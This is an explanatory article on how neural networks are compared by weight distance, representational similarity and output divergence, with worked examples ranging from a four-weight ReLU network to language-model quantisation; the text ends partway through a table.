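# Comparing neural networks by weights, representations and outputs: when the cheap measure tracks the expensive one

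## Three ways to compare two networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input in numerical form, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Training means changing the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. A small network that recognises handwritten digits has tens of thousands of weights, while large language models have billions.

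A network computes in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The final layer's numbers are the network's output, and the units between the input and the final layer are called hidden units. A network's architecture is the number of layers and units and the connections between them. Architecture alone determines very little about behaviour. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which computes logical AND, OR or XOR depending only on its weights.

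We can compare two networks by their weights, their activations or their outputs, and the reasons for doing so are mostly practical. An engineer who has compressed a model wants to know whether the smaller copy still behaves like the original, which is a question about outputs. Someone who plans to average the weights of two models wants to know whether they are functionally compatible, meaning that the networks, or parts of them, still work after being averaged or joined. (One way to join two networks is stitching, where a small trained layer connects the early layers of one to the late layers of the other.) People often use weights and activations as stand-ins for answering both kinds of question, but it is not obvious that these are suitable stand-ins.

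In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the most comprehensive survey of the subject, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) define 53 measures. They sort these into measures of representational similarity, which compare activations, and measures of functional similarity, which compare outputs. They cover weight comparison in only a few lines of an appendix. They conclude that we should not, in general, expect representational and functional scores to correlate.

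### Weights

Write all the weights of a network in a fixed order and the result is one long list, a vector θ. Do the same for a second network of the same architecture to get θ′. The Euclidean distance between them is ordinary straight-line distance, in as many dimensions as there are weights:

d(θ, θ′) = √[(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + (θ₂ − θ′₂)² + …]

The cosine measures the angle between the two vectors instead, with ‖θ‖ standing for the length of θ:

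cos(θ, θ′) = (θ₁θ′₁ + θ₂θ′₂ + …) / (‖θ‖ · ‖θ′‖)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Values close to 1 are misleading. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

A network with four weights is enough to show what can go wrong. It takes one number x, has two hidden ReLU units with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 1), and computes

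f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−x)

An input of 3 gives 6, and an input of −3 gives 3. As a vector the network is (1, −1, 2, 1).

Listing the two hidden units in the opposite order changes the vector to (−1, 1, 1, 2) but leaves the function the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The Euclidean distance from the original is √10, about 3.16, and the cosine is 2/7, about 0.29. Keeping the original order but multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 gives (10, −1, 0.2, 1). Because ReLU(10x) equals 10·ReLU(x), the two changes cancel and the function is again the same, yet the distance is now about 9.2. Changing only the last weight of the original, from 1 to −1, gives a distance of just 2 and a cosine of 5/7, about 0.71. But the output now has the wrong sign on every negative input. At x = −3, for example, it is −3 instead of 3.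 This variant is the closest to the original by both measures, even though it is the only one that computes a different function.

Weight symmetries are changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same, and large networks have them as well as small ones. Reordering the hidden units in a layer (permutation) is a symmetry with any activation function, and a layer with d hidden units has d! orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings and a hundred units have about 10¹⁵⁸. Scaling is a continuous symmetry, with one free positive factor per hidden unit, but it requires an activation function like ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

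*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the other symmetries. Networks that use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, lack the scaling symmetry but have a sign-flip symmetry, meaning that negating a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a much larger symmetry in their attention layers, which set how much each word draws on each other word. The query and key weight matrices in these layers affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and putting the inverse into the key matrix therefore gives a model with very different weights but the same output.

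Separately trained networks end up with different weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes networks trained on the same data from different starting weights as far apart in weight space while expressing similar functions. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models trained on a problem from number theory had widely different weights, but pairs of them gave the same prediction on 99.2% of test cases on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%.

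The obvious fix is to remove the symmetries before measuring. In a ReLU network, one can rescale each unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, multiply its outgoing weights by the factor removed, and then reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's, a step called weight alignment. In the four-weight example, this reduces the distance to the swapped and rescaled variants to 0 and leaves the distance to the altered one at 2. In a large network, the matching order is hard to find. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, adds that existing ways of ordering units are unstable, since a small change in the weights can change the order. He concludes that comparing weights directly does not reliably measure the functional similarity of ReLU networks, and he instead matches units by the inputs on which they are active. His conclusion seems right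 in general for unaligned weights, but it leaves open how well weight distance works for networks with a shared history, such as a model and a slightly retrained copy, whose units have not been reordered.

### Activations

Comparing activations means running both networks on the same n inputs and recording the outputs of the p units in a chosen layer. For each network, these outputs form a matrix with n rows and p columns, which is the network's representation of those inputs at that layer. For the four-weight network and the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the rows for the hidden layer are (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0).

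Comparing two such tables column by column would bring back the ordering problem. A representational similarity score has to stay the same under some transformations of the table, and the choice of transformations largely defines the score. Reordering columns is uncontroversial, but researchers disagreed about what else to include. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a score should not change under any invertible linear transformation, since the next layer of the network could always undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected on two grounds in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score gives the same value for essentially every representation, so it cannot tell them apart. They also observed that training is sensitive to these transformations, and that networks trained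 from different starting points agree on which directions in activation space are large, information that such a score discards. They proposed that the score should stay the same only under rotations and reflections (which include reorderings) and changes of overall scale.

Their measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, gets there by a detour. Instead of matching units across networks, it first asks, within each network separately, how similar every input is to every other input. Let X and Y be the two representations, with each column shifted so that its average is zero. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Rotating a representation leaves all these dot products unchanged, so the two matrices can be compared entry by entry. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives a quantity that simplifies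 to ‖YᵀX‖², where the double bars now mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the size of each matrix removes overall scale:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the linear version, which is the most commonly used. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two representations are identical up to rotation and scale. The two layers can have different numbers of units.

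Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the more direct route. It is the distance left over after rotating and reflecting one set of responses onto the other as closely as possible, as *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) puts it. Finding the best rotation requires no trial and error, because the answer has a closed form:

d²(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·N(XᵀY)

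Here N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes). Unlike CKA, the plain version depends on overall scale. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) therefore centres each representation and scales it to length 1 before computing the distance, which keeps the squared distance between 0 and 2.

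Both measures correctly match the swapped twin of the four-weight network to the original, with a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0. The rescaled twin also computes the same function as the original, but on the four inputs above, CKA falls to 0.92 and the squared Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling, rises to 0.14. This happens because multiplying one unit by 10 stretches the table in one direction only, which is neither a rotation nor a change of overall scale. The variant with the altered last weight has a CKA of 1 even though its outputs differ, because the altered weight comes after the hidden layer, which is identical to the original's.

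That last result illustrates a point in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. If two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone can account for the difference. But two networks can give the same outputs with dissimilar representations.

### Outputs

Outputs need no rotating or matching. The third number in a classifier's output is the probability of the third label, say "cat", in both networks. The simplest output-based measure compares accuracies, but this throws away nearly everything, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may be wrong on entirely different inputs. Disagreement keeps that information. It is the share of inputs on which the two predict different labels:

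disagreement = (number of inputs with different predicted labels) / n

The disagreement rate can be calculated from the two networks' predictions alone, without the correct answers, but interpreting it requires knowing how accurate the networks are. If one is wrong on 5% of inputs and the other on 8%, they must disagree on at least 3% and can disagree on at most 13%. A disagreement of 10% is therefore high for that pair, though it would be low for two poor classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues recommend versions of the measure that correct for error rates or for chance agreement.

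Disagreement also ignores confidence. A classifier that moves from 51% to 49% on "cat" has changed its label, while one that moves from 99% to 51% has not. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For one input, with p and q the two networks' probabilities over the labels c:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · log[p(c) / q(c)]

It is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. Take p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms KL(p‖q) is 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is 0.51. It also becomes infinite if q gives probability zero to something that p considers possible. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both troubles by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

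JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m)

For the same p and q, it is 0.10 in either order. The score for the two networks is the average over all inputs. The same formulas work for language models, which at each step output a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

The four-weight network outputs a plain number, but one can make a classifier of it by reading a positive output as "yes" and a negative one as "no". On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 the original says "yes" four times, and so do its swapped and rescaled twins. The network with the altered last weight answers "no" twice. The scores against the original are then:

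| Variant | Euclidean distance | Cosine | CKA, hidden layer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units swapped | 3.16 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| First unit rescaled | 9.2 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Last weight changed from 1 to −1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the last column distinguishes the variant that behaves differently, and it does so because two of the four inputs were negative. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the disagreement would have been 0, and any other output measure would also have shown no difference between the two networks.

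### What each comparison costs

Weight-space distance requires the full weights of both networks but no data. In its plain form, it also requires the same architecture, since otherwise the weight vectors have different lengths or their entries do not correspond. The calculation takes only one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A forward pass, which is one run of a network on one input, typically uses every weight at least once, so comparing two language models by their weights takes roughly as much arithmetic as running a single word through each.

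Representational measures can compare networks with different architectures, but they require more work. The researcher needs access to the internal activations of both networks. They then choose a layer in each network and a set of inputs, run the forward passes, and compute with matrices that grow with the number of inputs or units.

Output measures also need inputs and forward passes, but they require only queries to the model, not access to its internals. This makes them the only option for a commercial model behind a paid interface. The two networks can have any architecture as long as they share a set of possible outputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that, once the predictions have been collected, the computing time for most of these measures grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

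Calling weights the cheap measure and outputs the expensive one is therefore a little misleading. For many models, a few thousand forward passes take little compute, though the total can be large for the biggest models or for thousands of candidate models at once. Choosing and obtaining the inputs usually takes more effort. Two networks may agree closely on one set of inputs only because the set was easy. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those used for training or for the comparison, tend to reveal differences that familiar inputs don't.

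Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that no finite set of inputs can tell all ReLU networks apart. Three ReLU units can produce a triangular bump that is zero everywhere except on a short interval. For any finite list of test inputs, one network can have a bump in a gap between them, and a second network can have a different bump in the same gap or another one. The two networks then agree on every test input but compute different functions.

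For networks with smooth activation functions (analytic ones, such as tanh), comparing outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs is enough to tell whether two networks of the same architecture compute the same function, where q is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that means two billion and one inputs, far more than anyone uses. Sarangi and colleagues also give an approximate guarantee for ReLU networks. With enough inputs drawn at random from some distribution, any network that matches a given one on all of them is very probably close to it on average over that distribution. This is the guarantee that matters in practice, but it gives no assurance about kinds of input outside that distribution.

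A weight measure doesn't require choosing inputs, which is the better argument for wanting one. If weight distance tracked behaviour, we could use it to compare how two networks behave without guessing which inputs they will receive in use.

### How to test a stand-in

To find out whether a stand-in works, researchers take a collection of networks, compute both the stand-in and some measure of behaviour for each comparison, and check whether the two go together. The usual yardstick is rank correlation, which looks only at order. Suppose five comparisons, each between two networks, gave these results:

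| Comparison | Weight distance | Disagreement | Rank by distance | Rank by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 9% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 10% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho works from the gaps between the two ranks. With no ties and n comparisons it is

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of squared gaps) / (n(n² − 1))

The gaps here are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of comparisons both measures put in the same order. Five comparisons make ten pairs. Nine are in the same order and one, C and D, is reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both statistics run from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data, so the two are not interchangeable. When the stand-in is a similarity such as CKA and the behaviour measure is a difference,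 a good stand-in gives a negative value unless someone flips the sign first.

Ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how well a straight line fits the values. For the table it is 0.68, and it would be 0.80 if the distance for E were 5 instead of 50. Rho and tau would not change. This makes them more suitable here, because there is no reason to expect that doubling a Euclidean distance doubles the disagreement, and the scores being tested have different units and ranges. Rho and tau also suit the way people mostly use stand-ins, which is to pick the closest of several models or to rank candidates.

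Ding and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure for representations. They collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as the network's random starting weights or the depth of the layer, and use the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For each of the others, they compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. They then report the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

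The rank correlation depends heavily on which networks are in the collection. Almost any measure will do well at ordering a collection that runs from near-perfect copies to badly damaged networks. If all the networks behave alike, there is hardly an order to recover, so Ding and colleagues require sets with diverse behaviour. A high rank correlation, such as the 0.9 above, does not show how small a weight distance must be before one model can safely replace another. Ding and colleagues also argue that a correlation of 1 is too much to expect on any single test, because a distance between representations has to respond to every way in which two networks can differ, while accuracy on one task reflects only some of them.

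## One network followed through its training

Training a network produces a long series of related networks, one after each weight update. They share an architecture and a starting point, and training rarely reorders their hidden units, so the distance between their weights has a fair chance of tracking how differently they behave. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) ran an early direct test of this in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*.

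They trained a small convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters to every part of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The method was stochastic gradient descent. Each update computes the error on a small batch of images and moves the weights a little way in a direction that reduces it, and an epoch is one pass through all the training images. To compare two versions f and g of the network, they ran both on the same images and computed

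D(f, g) = √(average over inputs x of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²)

where f(x) is the list of ten probabilities that the network gives for image x. Like KL divergence, this output distance responds to changes in confidence, but it can never become infinite. They plotted it against the Euclidean distance between the weights for three kinds of comparison: one update with the next, one epoch with the next, and the untrained network with each later version.

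### What the plots showed

Weight distance is a good stand-in for output distance only if the ratio of output distance to weight distance stays roughly constant. This ratio was high early in training, when a small change in the weights changed the outputs a lot, and it fell as training went on. It settled at around epoch 60, which is also when the error on unseen images stopped improving. The weights and outputs kept changing from epoch to epoch after that, but in a steadier proportion.

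The correlation between weight distance and output distance depended on which versions of the network were compared. Between successive updates, the two were correlated late in training, but less so early on, when the network was learning fastest. Between successive epochs, the correlation was negative for most of training, so the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. When versions were compared with the untrained network, the two distances had a clean positive relationship, although its slope changed during training.

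That last result is weaker support for weight distance than it looks. Both distances start at zero and tend to grow as the network trains. Any two quantities that grow together over time have a rank correlation near 1, whether or not one helps predict the other at a given moment. The comparison between epochs removes most of this shared growth, and in that comparison weight distance failed as a stand-in for the other distance.

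A falling ratio of output distance to weight distance can produce a negative correlation, so the correlation doesn't show that moving the weights further in a given direction changes the outputs less. Suppose the weights move by 1 in an early epoch, when the ratio is 0.3, and by 2 in a later epoch, when the ratio is 0.05. The output distances are then 0.3 and 0.1, so the larger weight movement goes with the smaller output change.

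Details of the training method also mattered. Batch normalisation rescales the activations in a layer to a standard size, and weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each update. Without batch normalisation, the weights had to change more to produce the same change in output. The output distance between successive epochs grew during training without weight decay and shrank with it. The ratio still changed considerably during training in every variant, and Benjamin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the error settled after about one epoch. But a ratio measured on one network would be a poor guide to the ratio in another trained with different settings.

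A few hundred images were usually enough to estimate the output distance to within a few percent, but distances between epochs needed nearly 1,000. Because so few were needed, there was little reason to use weight distance when suitable images were available.

### Why equal steps have unequal effects

For a small weight change δ, the change in the output is approximately linear:

f(θ + δ) − f(θ) ≈ Jδ

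J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. Squaring the length of Jδ and averaging over inputs gives

D² ≈ δᵀGδ, where G is the average of JᵀJ

The squared output distance is therefore a quadratic form δᵀGδ in the weight change δ, where the matrix G depends on the network and the inputs. It reduces to the squared Euclidean distance between the weights, δᵀδ, when G is the identity matrix, meaning that every weight matters equally and no two weights interact.

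Take a network with two weights and

G = diag(100, 0.01)

A step of 0.1 in the first weight gives D² = 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the output changes by 1. The same step in the second weight gives D² = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so the output changes by 0.01, a hundredth as much. A step of 1 in the second weight is ten times as long as the step in the first weight but changes the output by only 0.1, a tenth as much.

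Weight symmetries guarantee that small steps in some directions barely change a network's output. For positive inputs, the four-weight network from the previous section reduces to f(x) = a·c·x, where a = 1 is the first unit's input weight and c = 2 is its output weight. At x = 1, a step of length 0.1 in the direction (2, 1), which raises both weights, changes the output by 0.228. A step of the same length in the direction (1, −2), which runs along the scaling symmetry, changes it by 0.004, because the effects of raising a and lowering c nearly cancel.

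For small steps, the ratio that Benjamin and colleagues measured depends on G and the step's direction, but not on its length. The ratio can fall because training turns towards directions that have little effect or because G shrinks. Growing confidence can shrink G. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the network's raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small change in score moves the probability about 25 times less at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Benjamin and colleagues measured probabilities, so growing confidence could explain part of the fall.

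It is unlikely to be the only cause, because Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, found a similar fall in raw scores while holding the learning rate (the setting that scales each update) fixed. They trained a small image classifier and a two-block transformer with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They estimated Jδ separately for each block of weights, using random combinations of the outputs so that they needed only one extra backward pass (the computation that yields slopes). The estimated effect on the output fell for most layers, though in the image classifier the effect of the input and hidden layers later rose again, and in the transformer the effect of the input embedding (the table that turns words into vectors) increased.

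The effect of updates also differed greatly between layers. In the transformer, updates to the second weight matrix of each feedforward block had about ten times the effect of updates to the final layer, even though the final layer produces the output directly. Plain Euclidean distance counts the squared changes in both equally.

### Weighting by the Fisher information

The obvious repair is to measure √(δᵀGδ) instead of √(δᵀδ). In the example with diag(100, 0.01), this weighted distance gives 1 and 0.01 for the two steps, matching the output changes. When the outputs are probabilities and the behaviour of interest is KL divergence, the matrix to use is the Fisher information F:

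KL(p_θ‖p_θ₊δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

For each input and label, the slopes of the label's log-probability with respect to all the weights form a vector, and multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives a matrix. F is the average of these matrices over inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The expansion has no linear term because KL is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there must be zero. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives the expansion for both orders of KL, which share this leading term, and states that the probabilities must be positive and vary smoothly with the parameters.

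For a coin, the approximation is accurate when the probability of heads changes slightly and poor when it changes a lot. If the parameter is the probability p of heads, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 for a fair coin. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.51 gives ½ × 4 × 0.01² = 0.0002, which agrees with the exact KL to three significant figures. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 0.32, whichever order the two coins are compared in. This is too low for both orders, since the exact values are 0.51 and 0.37, as in the previous section's example. Using the Fisher information at 0.9 instead gives 0.89, which is far too high.

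Networks have a further source of error, because weights in different layers multiply each other. In the four-weight network, the linear estimate of the output change for the step along (1, −2) is zero. That is nearly right for a step of length 0.1, but at length 1 the output at x = 1 falls by 0.4. The twin with swapped hidden units is a large weight change away and computes the same function, yet the estimate predicts that its output at x = 1 will be lower by 5. Fisher weighting therefore does not help with the ordering problem for separately initialised networks.

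*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) makes the same limited use of the linear term, scoring how sensitive a language model is to a small disturbance at a given point in training. To measure how far the disturbed and undisturbed models later drift apart, it trains both further and compares them, in 364 paired runs.

The other obstacle is the size of F, which has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. The most common shortcut keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for limiting how much a network forgets when it learns a new task, uses this shortcut. But the diagonal ignores how changes in different weights can cancel or reinforce each other. In the four-weight network at x = 1, the part of G for a and c has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 2 in the other two places. With the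 diagonal alone, the estimated output changes for the two steps of length 0.1 are 0.184 and 0.126. The true values are 0.228 and 0.004, so the diagonal greatly understates the difference between the steps.

Kronecker factorisation is a compromise that keeps some of the interactions within each layer by writing that layer's large matrix as a product of two small ones. *OptRot* (2025), a paper on storing language models at lower numerical precision, uses such a factorisation and treats the layers as independent. It describes the result as possibly inaccurate but says it takes less computation to minimise.

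### Estimating output distance without the data

Unlike Euclidean distance, Fisher-weighted distance requires data, because computing F takes inputs and backward passes. But once a summary of F has been stored, it can be used to estimate the output distance to any nearby network without the original inputs. This is useful when the training data are no longer available or are too large to process repeatedly.

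Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, asked whether a better summary exists. The quadratic formula amounts to replacing the network with one that is linear in its weights, and they suspected that this step did much of the damage. Their alternative linearises only the activation functions. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

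1. Run an input through the first network and record which hidden units are on.
2. Run the same input through the second network's weights, but force each unit to be on or off as it was in the first.
3. Take the difference between the two outputs.

This method keeps the products of weights across layers. For the step of length 1 in the four-weight network, it gives the correct fall of 0.4, because the same unit is on before and after the step. It gives the wrong output when units switch on or off. If a changed from 1 to −1, the first unit would turn off at x = 1 and the output would be 0, but the method would treat the unit as still on and give −2.

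The steps above use real inputs. To avoid needing them, Dhawan and colleagues store how often each unit was on, and the mean and covariance of the inputs. They draw random on/off patterns and artificial inputs with those statistics, or compute the average directly. They call this a Bernoulli gated linear network (BGLN). It stores the old weights, one number per hidden unit and the input statistics, while EWC stores two numbers per weight.

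For a direct test, they collected networks trained on image-classification tasks from CIFAR-100 with various learning rates and lengths of training, and compared estimated with true output distances for pairs of them:

| Estimate | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the weights | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Only activation functions linearised | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The advantage grew with the depth of the network, as one would expect if the products of weights across layers were responsible. But both estimates used the same real images, and anyone with those images could run both networks and measure the output distance directly. The figures therefore compare two approximations and don't show how well BGLN does with stored statistics alone. In separate plots, though, the data-free version came closer to the true distance than the linear estimate did.

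A second experiment tested the data-free version on a practical task, estimating how much a single training example influences a network. Dhawan and colleagues trained small networks on five regression datasets and chose 50 examples from each. For each example, they adjusted the weights to raise the error on it while penalising changes in the outputs on the training data, and recorded how much the error rose. They then repeated this with approximations of the output distance. The rank correlation with the results from the true distance ranged across datasets from 0.30 to 0.70 for EWC's diagonal Fisher and from 0.83 to 0.99 for BGLN.

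A third method, which linearises the problem but can use the full data, scored between 0.86 and 0.98 and scored higher than BGLN on two of the datasets. Linearising therefore introduced little error here, presumably because removing one example requires only a small change to the network. Most of the diagonal method's error probably comes from ignoring the interactions between weights.

The gains varied more when the estimates served as penalties against forgetting. On a sequence of five MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 63.1% with EWC and 99.7% with BGLN. On the harder CIFAR-100 sequence, it was 71.6% with EWC and 77.8% with the best data-free version of BGLN, which kept separate statistics for each class.

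### Weights that drift while outputs barely move

The networks in these studies were small. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) follows the much larger Pythia language models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. It estimates the KL divergence between copies from the probability each one gave to 10,000 texts. For the model with 410 million weights, the KL divergence between copies 1,000 updates apart fell from 0.069 bits per byte of text after 10,000 updates to 0.023 after 100,000.

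Smaller updates alone could produce a fall like that. Kishino and colleagues therefore measured how fast each distance grows with the number of updates separating two copies. Between updates 120,000 and 130,000, squared weight distance grew roughly in proportion to the gap, as in a random walk, while KL grew only as about the 0.2 power of the gap. A gap ten times as long multiplied squared weight distance by about 10 and KL by about 1.6. Early in training the powers were much closer, at 1.2 for squared weight distance and 0.8 for KL.

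Benjamin and colleagues found a steady ratio late in training, but they held the gap between copies fixed at one update or one epoch. In Pythia, KL per unit of squared weight distance falls about sixfold when the gap is ten times as long, so a ratio measured on neighbouring copies would greatly overstate the output difference between distant ones. Both distances still grow with the gap within a single late stretch of training, so weight distance could rank the copies by output difference reasonably well but give badly wrong sizes for those differences.

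Kishino and colleagues suggest that the cause is permutation symmetry, which they link to directions in which the Fisher information is zero. They call their analysis preliminary, and permutation seems an incomplete explanation. Small updates can follow a continuous symmetry but generally not a permutation, because swapping two units is a jump to a distant point. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that the relative scale of the query and key matrices, which can change without affecting the output, drifted during training in the 410-million-weight Pythia model. The logarithm of the ratio between them started near 0 and reached 1.86 in some deep layers. In the model with a billion weights, it stayed within 0.04, yet the output was similarly stable, with KL growing as the 0.20 power of the gap, so drift in this one scale cannot be the general cause either.

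A simpler possibility is that the weights drift freely in every direction that has little effect on the output, whether or not an exact symmetry is the reason, while training corrects any drift in directions that have a large effect. The weight distance would then keep growing while the output varied only within a small region.

Two networks can also differ in both weights and outputs. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) compared two training runs on CIFAR-10, one with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The runs ended about as far from each other in weight space as from their starting point, and their outputs on 10,000 test images also differed substantially.

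Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroMAG*, provide a case in which weight error got the order right but not the size. Their system generates the weights of small add-on modules for models that interpret brain recordings, and it learns in two stages to reproduce reference modules. They trained it with and without a term that rewards matching the reference module's predictions. Errors in the table are relative to the full system:

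| Prediction-matching term | Weight error | KL from reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both stages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.4% |
| Second stage only | 1.05 | 1.31 | 72.3% |
| First stage only | 1.08 | 1.48 | 71.8% |
| In neither | 1.14 | 1.82 | 70.5% |

Dropping the term from the first stage reduced weight error by 6% in the modules reconstructed in that stage. In the modules that the finished system generates, it raised weight error by 5% and KL by 31%. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 6% fall and the 31% rise, which come from different sets of modules. For the finished modules, weight error ranks all four versions in the same order as KL and accuracy, but the differences in weight error are much smaller than those in KL, with a 14% increase in weight error accompanying an 82% increase in KL. Even if KL grew with the square of the weight error, a 14% increase would raise KL by only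 about 30%.

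## A language model and its compressed copy

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer, often 8, 4 or 3, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a small group of weights, divides the range from the smallest to the largest into equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest end of a step. With 3 bits there are eight possible values, so if a group runs from −0.7 to 0.7, the values are 0.2 apart and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.3.

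The quantised copy keeps the original's architecture and the order of its hidden units, and no weight changes much. These are about the best conditions for comparing two networks by weight-space distance.

Engineers usually judge the copy by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)]

The text has N tokens (words or word fragments), and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/6 would have a perplexity of 6. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.61 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

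### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, give a formula for how much quantisation raises perplexity. Let W_l be the original weights of layer l (meaning a single weight matrix) and Ŵ_l the quantised ones. The relative squared error of the layer is

t_l² = E‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖² / ‖W_l‖²

where E is the average over any randomness in the method. If these errors are small enough in every layer, then

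E[PPL(Ŵ)] ≈ PPL(W) + Σ α_l · t_l²

The coefficient α_l measures how sensitive perplexity is to error in layer l, and it does not depend on the quantisation method. The rise in perplexity is linear in the squared error, so doubling every error quadruples the rise.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity. This is unnecessary if the quantisation errors average to zero.
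2. Perplexity has three continuous derivatives near those weights.
3. After scaling by the size of each layer's weights, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is roughly diagonal, with the same value for every weight in a layer.

The first assumption removes the linear term from the local expansion, and the second keeps the terms beyond the quadratic one small. The third, by far the strongest assumption, turns the quadratic term into a plain sum of squared errors, but the evidence for it is thin. A single matrix in OPT-125M, a small language model, has 589,824 weights, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries. Malinovskii and colleagues therefore computed the Hessian only for samples of up to 1,800 weights. They saw a clear diagonal pattern, which supports the claim that weights do not interact much but does not establish that the diagonal entries are equal. The sample that covered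 every layer included only 25 weights from each, so it would almost certainly miss a rare weight with exceptional curvature.

To find α_l, they add random noise to one layer at a time, measure perplexity at 15 noise levels, and fit a line. The weight measure is therefore scaled using perplexity, an output measure, but once the coefficients are known, they can predict the perplexity of any new quantised copy from the weights alone.

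Malinovskii and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B at widths from 2 to 8 bits. Predicted and measured perplexity were close above about 3 bits and diverged below that. Their published perplexities also allow a rough check. In three of the copies, they rounded weights in pairs to the nearest point on a grid. The squared error of such a grid is roughly inversely proportional to its number of points, which gives the estimates in the third column:

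| Bits per weight | Grid points | Squared error (4.25 bits = 1) | Rise in perplexity | Rise (4.25 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 361 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4.02 | 256 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
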